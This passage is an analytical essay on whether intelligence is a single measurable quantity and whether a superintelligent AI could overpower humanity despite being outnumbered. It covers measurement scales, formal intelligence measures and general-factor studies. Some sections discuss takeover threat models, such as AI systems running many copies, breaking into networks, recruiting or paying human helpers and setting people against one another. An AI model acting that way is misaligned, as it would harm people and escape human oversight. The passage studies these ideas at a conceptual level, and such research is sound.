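# Whether intelligence is a single measurable quantity, and whether a superintelligent system could overpower humanity despite being outnumbered

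## The two arguments and the terms they use

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, trace the idea to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Good expected such a machine to design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers have worried that a superintelligence could overpower humanity, and sceptics have answered them with two short arguments.

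One of these starts from numbers. Call it the adding argument:

1. Each person has some amount of intelligence.
2. Amounts of intelligence add, so a group has the total of what its members have.
3. Eight billion people have a larger total than any machine.
4. In a conflict, the side with more intelligence wins.
5. So no machine could overpower humanity.

Part of this reasoning appears in a VentureBeat opinion piece, which describes humanity's numbers, "more than 8 billion at the moment", as an advantage people still have when AI can outperform every individual. Its author builds systems that link groups of people in real time, and so does not rely on headcount alone. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, applies a similar idea to weapons. She argues that if a hundred thousand people need a few years to make a fantastic new weapon, expecting an entity somewhat smarter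 than one person to make a better one is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand". Grace is discussing machines only somewhat more capable than the best human, and she allows that on some problems a group can do no better than its best member.

Like the sceptics, Bostrom adds human minds together into a total, though he takes the danger seriously. He imagines a machine that first matches "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity" and then far exceeds it, reaching what he calls strong superintelligence.

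The other argument starts from what intelligence is. Call it the no-single-scale argument:

1. Intelligence is not one quantity. It is a collection of different abilities.
2. "Far more intelligent than humans" means something only if intelligence is one quantity.
3. So the phrase means nothing, and superintelligence is not a coherent idea.
4. An incoherent idea does not describe a threat.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept". He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus from least to most intelligent. A squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly expects machines to differ from people in the same way, ahead in some respects but not "above" them.

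Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly, separates two claims that he treats as one: that intelligence has many dimensions (premise 1), and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless (premise 2). Premise 1 can be true even if premise 2 is false, and many people accept only premise 1. Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend a careful version of it, in which no single number can sum up general intelligence without arbitrary choices. But they also judge a general superintelligence less likely than a machine with striking strengths and gaps, and that judgement of probability would make little sense if the idea of a general superintelligence were incoherent. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, answer no in If Anyone Builds It's *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*

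The two arguments cannot both be sound, because adding up the intelligence of eight billion people requires a quantity to add, and premise 1 of the no-single-scale argument rules that quantity out. Someone can still use them in sequence, with the second as a fallback in case the first fails. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel does roughly this in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. He thinks a true superintelligence is probably incoherent. He then supposes, for the sake of argument, a machine a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people work on, and maintains that it would still lose a war against humanity, which has "so many resources and numbers and momentum". This is consistent, but the fallback has to work without the doubt about coherence, because it starts by assuming that a superintelligence is coherent. Hoel's fallback also relies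 on resources and position as much as on the number of minds, which makes it stronger than an argument based on a sum of intelligence.

### Definitions

**Intelligence** here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use nearly the same wording, and add that the ability works by using information. The definition covers persuading, planning and running a company as well as solving puzzles. A program that plays chess well but cannot do other tasks, such as finding its way to city hall, has little intelligence in this sense. Intelligence in this sense comes in degrees, but the definition does not specify how to weigh success at one goal against failure at another.

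This report uses **superintelligence** in Bostrom's sense, which compares a system with the cognitive performance of humans. A system could meet that definition and still be less capable than humanity working together. Grace's "superhuman" systems need only be somewhat more capable than the most capable person, while Bostrom's "strong superintelligence" must far exceed humanity as a whole. People who disagree about whether "superhuman AI" could defeat us may therefore be thinking of machines with very different abilities.

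**Power** is the ability to bring about outcomes despite resistance from others. Intelligence is one source of it. Grace lists money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness among the other sources. For example, a head of government of average intelligence has more power than a brilliant prisoner.

To **overpower** humanity is to kill people, subdue them or permanently shut them out of decisions, despite their combined resistance. Holden Karnofsky sets a similar test in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, where defeat means that "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He expressly excludes subtler harms, such as AI making the public less informed. A machine does not meet this demanding standard merely by beating the market, outmaneuvering an army or doing great damage before somebody switches it off.

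The discussion that follows does not address whether an AI system would want to overpower anyone. Karnofsky also sets that question aside. He supposes that "for some weird reason" people keep building systems that coordinate against them, and asks what would happen next. Motive matters a great deal to how worried anyone should be, but it has no bearing on whether intelligence is a single measurable quantity or whether the larger side wins.

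### Scales and sums

Numbers assigned to things can carry different kinds of information. The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens classified scales of measurement by type in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which became the standard reference. Three of his types matter here.

An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. For example, the hardness scale for minerals runs from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest. The numbers show which of two minerals is harder but not by how much, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well.

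An *interval* scale has equal steps as well as an order, but its zero is a matter of convention. Celsius is the usual example. The step from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the step from 20°C to 30°C, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. Ratios, however, change with the scale. The number 20 is twice 10, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. The factor of two comes from where Celsius places its zero, so it doesn't show that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C.

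A *ratio* scale has equal steps and a true zero. Length, mass and duration are measured on ratio scales, as is temperature in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. In kelvins, 10°C is about 283 and 20°C is about 293, so 20°C is about 3.5 percent hotter. Values on a ratio scale can be converted only by multiplying them all by the same number, as from inches to centimetres, so "twice as much" stays true in any unit.

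Stevens classified intelligence scales as ordinal. He thought psychologists could usefully try to bring them closer to interval scales, and saw no need to say "what zero intelligence would mean". Such scales are enough to rank people, but not to add up their intelligence.

Suppose three people score 1, 2 and 3 and a machine scores 4. The people's total is 6, which is higher than the machine's score. But if the scale is ordinal, only the order of the scores matters, so the machine's 4 could be replaced with a 10, which is higher than the people's total. A ranking therefore doesn't determine which side has the larger total.

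An interval scale does not justify the sum either. If every person scores 100 and a machine scores 1,000, eleven people together outscore the machine. An interval scale allows us to subtract 90 from every score, which leaves each person with 10 and the machine with 910, so it now takes ninety-two people to outscore it. If we subtract another 10, each person has 0, and all eight billion people together still total 0. The differences between scores stay the same throughout. The result changes only because we moved the zero, and where we place it reflects no fact about people or machines.

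So the adding argument needs at least a ratio scale, but a ratio scale is not enough. Temperature in kelvins has a true zero, yet pouring a litre of water at 300 kelvins into another litre at 300 kelvins makes two litres that are still at 300 kelvins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that addition is meaningful only if the things measured can be ordered and can be combined in a way that behaves like adding numbers. Rods laid end to end and weights heaped on one pan of a balance combine in this way. For minds, the nearest equivalent is people working on a problem together, and only evidence about groups can show whether a group performs like the sum of its members.

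Intelligence could still be measurable even if it does not add, so this does not prove the no-single-scale argument. Stevens observed that not all measurement is based on physical addition, and many useful scientific quantities, such as density, do not add when objects are combined. Intelligence could also turn out to be many quantities, some of which add.

### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*), in something like the way that humans are more intelligent than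 other animals.

The forms differ in how easily they can be compared in multiples. Speed is the easiest because time has a ratio scale. A mind that finishes the same work in a tenth of the time is ten times as fast, and saying so requires no theory of intelligence. Members of a collective can be counted, although ten times the members need not give ten times the result. Quality is the hardest to compare this way, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, remarks that it is "not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor". The claim that a machine is a hundred times smarter than a person is therefore clear if it refers to speed, but may not be definite if it refers to quality, even though a large difference in quality could still be real.

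Existing systems fit none of these descriptions neatly. Chess programs play far better than any human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel noted in February 2026 that language models scored above the human average on IQ tests and took in vast amounts of text, but that AI systems struggled to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably or to match human hands. This mix of abilities does not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires a wide lead in virtually all domains.

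### What rejecting the arguments leaves open

Rejecting both arguments does not settle whether a machine would overpower humanity. If intelligence does not add up across people, then having eight billion of them is not reassuring in itself, but they would still have the factories, the armies and control of the power supply. If the no-single-scale argument fails, then "far more intelligent than humans" is meaningful, but a machine that fits the description could still lose, much as a superb chess player loses with only a king and pawns.

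Accepting the early premises of the adding argument does not settle it either. Premise 3 compares humanity with a machine of fixed size, but Karnofsky gives a reason to think machines might not stay outnumbered. Working from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that the computing power used to create the first AI system able to do roughly the intellectual work of a human could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and he expects the copies to earn money that would pay for more. The figure depends on assumptions about future computing costs, so it is better taken as an illustration than a forecast.

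Premise 4 is weaker still. *How can an AGI be smarter than all of humanity?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks) points out that a system less intelligent than all of humanity combined might still overpower it. Humanity's combined intelligence gives it little advantage because people cannot apply all of it to the same problem at the same time. Humanity is also not unified, and the system could set people against one another or pay some of them to work for it.

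The no-single-scale argument goes wrong in its last two steps. A machine that could break into computer networks, design weapons and recruit human helpers much better than the people trying to stop it would be dangerous whether or not those skills belong on one scale. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares this to a forest fire, which burns people who know nothing about the chemistry of combustion. The comparison establishes less than it is meant to, because superintelligence, unlike fire, has never been observed. But the paper is right that the danger would come from particular abilities used against particular defences, and those can be compared one at a time.

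## Whether intelligence can be defined as one quantity

Anyone can produce a single number for intelligence by listing abilities, scoring each one and deciding how much each counts. So the fact that abilities differ is not enough to rule out a single scale. Every way of weighting them would also have to be arbitrary. The computer scientists Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter made the most ambitious attempt to find weights that are not arbitrary.

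### A score over all computable environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a measure of intelligence meant to apply to people, dogs, flies and machines. IQ cannot do this because an IQ score only shows where a person stands relative to other people. The paper starts from experts' informal definitions, takes their common core to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses that idea as a formula.

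The formula concerns an *agent*, which can be a person, an animal or a program, and an *environment*, which can be anything from a guessing game to a chess match. The two interact in cycles. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that records progress towards the goal. The agent's "universal intelligence" is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
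- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
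- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. It halves with every extra bit of complexity.

For example, an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. Earning half the available reward in the simpler environment adds 512 times as much to an agent's score as earning all of it in the more complex one.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the data. IQ tests reward people for following this principle. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

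The score puts simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores badly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores badly because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well scores higher than Deep Blue. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and picks the action with the best expected result, scores highest, but no real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would rank. They thought people might not score much above some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

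So intelligence can be defined as one quantity, but that definition doesn't justify adding up people's scores. No agent can score above 1, not even humanity acting as a single agent. Yet if each person scored 0.001, the scores of eight billion people would add up to 8 million.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore set out to estimate it with a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The weights are a bigger problem for the definition than the difficulty of calculating the score, which is not a serious objection.

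### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, and many such machines are possible. Switching machines changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits. But each bit doubles or halves a weight, so a 20-bit shift changes it by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter conceded that a different machine could change which of two agents ranks higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machine was simple.

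*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. It describes an environment in which one first action brings full reward forever and the other brings none. If the reference machine is chosen so that this environment has a very short program and takes 99.9 percent of the weight, every agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do. Using constructions of this kind, Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI can score close to the minimum and that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

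Leike and Hutter's proofs use contrived machines, which they call unnatural, so the proofs don't show that switching between two sensible machines would much change the ratings of, say, a person and a chess program. However, there is no criterion for "sensible". One researcher tried to find the natural machines by asking how easily each can simulate the others, but the calculation has no solution. Another approach is to require that programs translate easily to and from a standard machine, but that standard would still have to be chosen.

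Even with an agreed machine, the weights may favour the wrong environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text. Running a company or fighting a war would take far more to describe, so two agents could differ enormously at both and still get nearly the same score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies the weights.

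### Skill against speed of learning

Legg and Hutter's score measures results. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that results are the wrong thing to measure, because developers can improve them without making a program more intelligent. They can build knowledge of the task into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did with chess, or give it huge amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and could still handle only a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

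Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. *Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system starts with. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a good solution has to depart from the simplest one that worked in training. *Value* is how much we care about the task.

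Suppose two programs learn the same unfamiliar game, which has a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first reaches a skill of 80 with priors and experience totalling 0.5, so it scores 80 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 80. The second reaches a skill of 90 but needs priors and experience totalling 5, so it scores 90 × 0.5 ÷ 5 = 9. The first program is almost nine times as intelligent by this measure, even though the second plays better.

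This is also a single number, but Chollet does not claim it is universal. He calls the values subjective and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to place every agent on one absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so it makes sense to call someone fit, but even the fittest person could not function on the surface of Venus. He thinks human minds are specialised in the same way. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest. He therefore wants to measure machines against humans on tasks that matter to humans. On that basis, he sees no reason why a machine couldn't surpass us, either by learning more efficiently or by covering a broader range of tasks.

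Chollet says that defining intelligence as efficient learning is one useful definition among many, and his critics mostly agree. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that the definition fits how people talk about children, since we call a child gifted for learning quickly rather than for knowing many facts. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI, the set of puzzles Chollet designed to test the idea, may measure only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

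A machine's skill matters to whether it could overpower humanity, regardless of how it acquired that skill, because a weapon works equally well whether its designer learned quickly or slowly. Learning efficiency becomes important when people respond with something the machine has never encountered, because it then has to adapt with little practice. A machine could be far ahead of us in skill and behind us in learning efficiency, or the reverse, and neither definition provides a way to weigh one against the other.

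### Weights and dominance

The following example shows what depends on the weights given to tests and what does not. Suppose systems A and B each take tests of programming, negotiation and machinery repair. An examiner hiring for a software company weights the tests at 50, 30 and 20 percent, while an examiner who runs a factory weights them at 20, 30 and 50 percent. System C is added later.

| System | Programming | Negotiation | Repair | Software company's total | Factory's total |
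|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 20 | 64 | 43 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 80 | 54 | 66 |
| C | 95 | 70 | 85 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

The software company ranks A above B, and the factory ranks B above A. Neither is mistaken, because there is no fact about whether A or B is more intelligent overall.

C comes first for both examiners, and would for any other examiner who gave every test some weight. C leads A by 5 points in programming, 20 in negotiation and 65 in repair, so any positive weights give C a higher total than A. The same reasoning puts C above B. One system *dominates* another when it is at least as good at everything compared and better at something.

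Dominance depends only on the order of the scores on each test, so the tests can be ordinal and don't have to share a unit. But it gives very little information about the size of the difference. C leads A by 21.5 points under one weighting and 39.5 under the other, so there is still no single answer to how much more intelligent C is.

Dominance also requires a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that across all computable environments, no agent dominates another. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards one forever and gives the other nothing from the first moment their actions differ. This is why the phrase "domains of interest" matters in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Someone still has to choose which tasks count, but that is far less demanding than deciding how much each task counts.

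### The case for strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the most careful recent argument against a single scale. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
2. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and a system can be good with some and poor with others.
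3. There is no definitive list of these kinds and no correct set of weights for them.
4. So any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary, and it throws away a great deal of information wherever abilities are only weakly correlated.
5. AI systems have a different architecture and history from humans, so their strengths and weaknesses will probably form unfamiliar patterns.
6. So we should expect machines with extraordinary strengths and surprising gaps, rather than one that outdoes us at virtually every intellectual task.

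They call the pattern in step 5 *strange intelligence*, in contrast with the *familiar intelligence* of minds that work like ours. It can appear within a single field, where a system might combine superhuman insight with an error few people would make.

Steps 1 to 4 are largely right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a "Model X" that gives some system an intelligence of 3.56, and argue that there will always be an equally plausible "Model Y" that gives a very different figure. The disagreement between the software company and the factory is a small example of this problem, and the dispute over reference machines is a mathematical example. But the second half of step 4 depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. If they turned out to be strongly correlated, as scores on human mental tests are to some degree, a single number would lose less information.

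Step 4 rules out only a scale that ranks every pair of systems, and C still outranks A and B without one. Similarly, a machine that surpassed us at every task of interest would be more capable than us under Model X, Model Y and every other model that gives those tasks positive weight.

Steps 5 and 6, which are predictions about engineering, address whether such a machine is likely. A different architecture is a good reason to expect the machine to make different errors, but a weaker reason to expect it to stay worse than us at any particular task, since it could reach our level by another route and continue past it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare classifiers that recognise images by unfamiliar methods with animals that evolved flight separately. Separate origins explain why the animals' wings differ, but they don't prevent one animal from flying better than another in every respect.

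Kelly made an earlier version of the argument in The Technium. He argues against the idea that minds form a ladder, with animals below humans and machines about to climb above them, and compares it to the discredited idea of evolution as a ladder. He also argues from engineering that no machine will surpass humans at everything, because a design cannot be best at everything and so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialised ones. He compares this to the industrial revolution, which in 200 years has produced machines that beat people at every physical feat but no single machine that beats an average person at all of them.

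The trade-off is real, but it is between general and specialised machines. A general AI could lose to the best chess program and still beat every human at chess. A system with far more computing power than another can also be better at many things at once, because it has more to divide among them. Kelly's prediction that "no one entity will do all we do better" is also hard to reconcile with his claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If we can understand what it would mean for one entity to do everything better than we do, the phrase has at least one clear meaning.

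In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a one-dimensional, potentially infinite quantity and even writes differential equations for its growth. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but argued that Bostrom's conclusions depend on it, especially the conclusion that machines will pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. He accepted that processing speed and memory size are real quantities, but said that nobody knows how they relate to intelligence.

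*Davis on AI capability and motivation* is a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It quotes Bostrom's remark that one could replace the single dimension with a profile of many abilities, and his warning that learning an AI's IQ was 6,455 would give us "no idea of what such an AI could actually do". It then restates the argument for rapid growth in a form taken from the philosopher David Chalmers. In this version, people build a system that programs better than they do, that system builds an even better programmer, and various reasoning abilities improve along with programming.

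This version of the argument doesn't use a scale of intelligence, but it does require abilities to improve together. They would be guaranteed to do so if intelligence were a single quantity. Without that guarantee, other abilities might lag far behind one that improves rapidly, and MIRI lists whether they would as an open question. Davis was therefore right that the argument's proponents have more to prove without a single scale, though he was wrong if he thought the argument fails without one.

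### Near-dominance and blind spots

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence is not a simple scalar. They reply in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this is also true of animals, yet humans "blow chimpanzees out of the water". They think a similar gap could open between machines and humans, even without a single scale to measure it. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, from the same work, they compare a brother and sister. If he composes better music and she writes better novels, it may be hard to say who is smarter. But if he is better at one thing and she is better at two thousand, Yudkowsky and Soares think it is silly to insist that the siblings are equally smart.

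Together, these replies defeat the claim that talk of greater intelligence must be meaningless. In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Scott Alexander makes the general point that the arguments need intelligence to exist only in the "normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist". People can sensibly say that a lion is stronger than a mouse without having a single unit for biting, lifting and pulling.

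The sister does not dominate her brother, however, because she is better at nearly everything but not everything, so their ranking still depends on how the skills are weighted. Suppose a machine leads humans by 10 points at each of 2,000 skills and trails them by 50 points at one. With equal weights, its average lead is still almost 10 points. Humans rank higher only if that one skill carries more than a sixth of the total weight, which would be hard to defend in a general ranking.

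A conflict is different because opponents can choose what to test. If people find a skill the machine is weak at and can exploit it, the outcome may depend almost entirely on that skill, and the machine's average performance is then a poor guide. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) favor measuring the breadth of a system's performance instead of its intelligence. They point out that two systems with the same average can fail at very different tasks. One might fail only at the hardest tasks and the other only at trivial ones, and an opponent could exploit the second far more easily.

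This has happened on a small scale. Chollet reports that within days of OpenAI Five becoming available to the public, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it. Researchers have also found ways to make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rightly say that such errors don't prove a lack of general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that humans lack it. But one dependable error in the right place is enough for an attacker, even if the target is intelligent.

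Five's opponents had advantages that humanity might not have. They could lose as many games as they liked without harm while they looked for a weakness. A weakness would help humanity only if people found it in time, could exploit it before the machine corrected it, and could steer the conflict towards it. It would also have to be a weakness in something that matters. Squirrels, for example, have a better memory for acorns than we do, but this gives them no power over us. The machine could also look for our weaknesses.

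So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a machine could be far more capable than humans even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale and the machine isn't better at everything. The comparison with chimpanzees cannot settle whether such a machine would overpower humanity, because people would try to study the machine's errors and plan around them, which chimpanzees never did with humans.

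### Superintelligence without a scale

Another definition deals with blind spots directly. An agent is *efficient* relative to you, according to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". This covers both beliefs and plans:

- In *epistemic efficiency*, you cannot predict the direction in which the agent's estimates will be wrong. It may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you can't know that its guess will be 10 percent too high. Any reasoning that told you so would be available to the agent, which would correct its guess.
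- In *instrumental efficiency*, you cannot think of a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it picks.

The share prices of large companies come close to epistemic efficiency over short periods. They are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction. Arbital's example of instrumental efficiency is a modern chess program facing an ordinary player. If the program makes a move that looks like a blunder, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. The entry does not extend this to the best human players with hours to think, who might still find a better move. According to the entry, no instrumentally efficient agent is known outside very limited domains, and corporations do not qualify because outsiders can often see their mistakes.

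An agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity, in every domain, would almost certainly be a superintelligence. An agent meets this standard if no person or institution can predict its errors or find a better plan. Applying the standard doesn't require units, weights, a zero point or a sum of human intelligence, because it compares the agent only with the best prediction or strategy that any person or institution can produce. It also rules out blind spots like the one that led to OpenAI Five's defeats, since a player with a strategy that reliably beats a program can predict mistakes that the program fails to account for.

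Efficiency is not invincibility. An efficient agent makes the best of the options it has, and those may all be bad.

Being far more capable than people also doesn't guarantee efficiency. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry offers a proof that it does. If humans could predict one of a superintelligence's errors, the superintelligence, being better at predicting its own errors, could predict it too and would remove it. But this assumes that the machine is better than humans at finding its own mistakes in every field, and a machine with blind spots might be worse at this. Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains, which allows for this exception.

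The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected, in a comment on the same entry, that epistemic efficiency is "not a necessary condition for almost anything". He reads the term as roughly "smarter in every way", whereas the systems people usually discuss are smarter than humans in some ways. He sees no sudden change in economic value, or in the difficulty of making a system safe, when a system goes from being smarter in some ways to being smarter in every way. In his view, the only thing that changes at that point is how hard it is for humans to do anything useful.

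A participant in the thread defends efficiency as a plausible result of enough cognitive power, and as a quick answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will make a mistake that a human can easily spot. The same participant concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. Christiano has the stronger argument about danger, because a machine that made obvious mistakes in some fields could still overpower people if it was good enough at the things that decided the conflict and nobody could exploit those mistakes.

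## What test scores show about a general factor

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single score for intelligence depends partly on whether people or machines that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have studied this in people for more than a century. More recently, researchers have applied the same statistical methods to AI models' scores on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test tasks.

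### How to extract a general factor

Suppose four people take three tests.

| Person | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Ben | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| Cara | 55 | 45 | 65 |
| Dan | 65 | 65 | 55 |

The first step is to correlate each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls in a perfectly straight line as the other rises. Here vocabulary has a correlation of 0.8 with both arithmetic and puzzles, while arithmetic and puzzles have a correlation of 0.4 with each other. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests correlates positively, a *positive manifold*.

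We can then look for one number per person that captures as much of the table as possible. First, we rescale each test so that its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1, which gives the three tests a total variance of 3. Then we multiply each test by a weight, add up the results for each person, and choose the weights that spread the four people out the most. The squares of the weights have to sum to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the spread. The best weights here are 0.64 for vocabulary and 0.54 for each of the other two tests. The weighted sum is the *first principal component*, and its variance is 2.35, or 78 percent of the total.

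A first component is a *general factor* if it gives every test a positive weight and accounts for a large share of the variance. In this example it ranks Dan first, then Cara, Ben and Ann. It doesn't show that Ben beat Cara at arithmetic, which belongs to the other 22 percent of the variance. A related method, factor analysis, first sets aside the variation unique to each test, so its percentages are similar but not identical.

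Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, so researchers often run a *parallel analysis*. They compare the components in the real data with those in random data of the same size, and keep only the real components that are clearly larger than their random counterparts.

A general factor describes differences within the group that took the tests. If all four people gained 20 points on every test, the correlations and the 78 percent would stay the same. A score of zero on the factor marks the group's average, not an absence of intelligence. So even a very strong general factor would not provide the true zero that the adding argument depends on.

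### The general factor in people

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence", or *g*, explains the correlations. Researchers have since found the same pattern across many sets of tests, populations and cultures. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component of the scores typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of their variance. For a set of ten tests, that corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.33 to 0.56, which is low enough that many people can be good at one thing and poor at another.

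Psychologists have found that separate sets of tests, meant to measure different abilities, produced general factors that correlated with one another above 0.95. This suggests that the general factor, *g*, is not just a product of the particular tests used. Scores on *g* also help predict education, job performance and health.

There are three main explanations of why the tests correlate. Spearman's was that they all draw on a single underlying ability, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. Later researchers have identified this ability with the speed or efficiency of the nervous system, or with a particular brain network. If any version of this explanation is right, *g* measures an amount of something that each person has.

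Godfrey Thomson offered a different explanation in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share about 36 processes, so their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. The scores will show a strong general factor even though the mind has no general ability. More recent "process overlap" theories develop the same idea.

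The third explanation, which psychologists call mutualism, is that abilities help one another grow. A child who reads well picks up more from a mathematics textbook, and a child who reasons well works out the meanings of more words. Abilities that started out independent therefore become correlated by adulthood.

All three explanations predict a positive manifold, so finding one does not show which is right. Krakauer distinguishes between *psychometric g*, the statistical pattern, and *psychological g*, a single capacity that causes it. Psychologists who reject psychological *g* still accept some version of psychometric *g*. On their view, *g* is like an index of share prices, which usefully summarises a market but does not make any share rise or fall.

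### The general factor in AI models

In the best-known early study of this kind on AI, published in 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined 591 language models on 12 tests. They found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests and a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variance. They preferred to call it a factor of achievement because the scores looked to them more like acquired knowledge than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

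Later studies have found something similar with newer models and different benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and parallel analysis supported keeping only that one. Every benchmark had a *loading* (its correlation with the factor) above 0.76.

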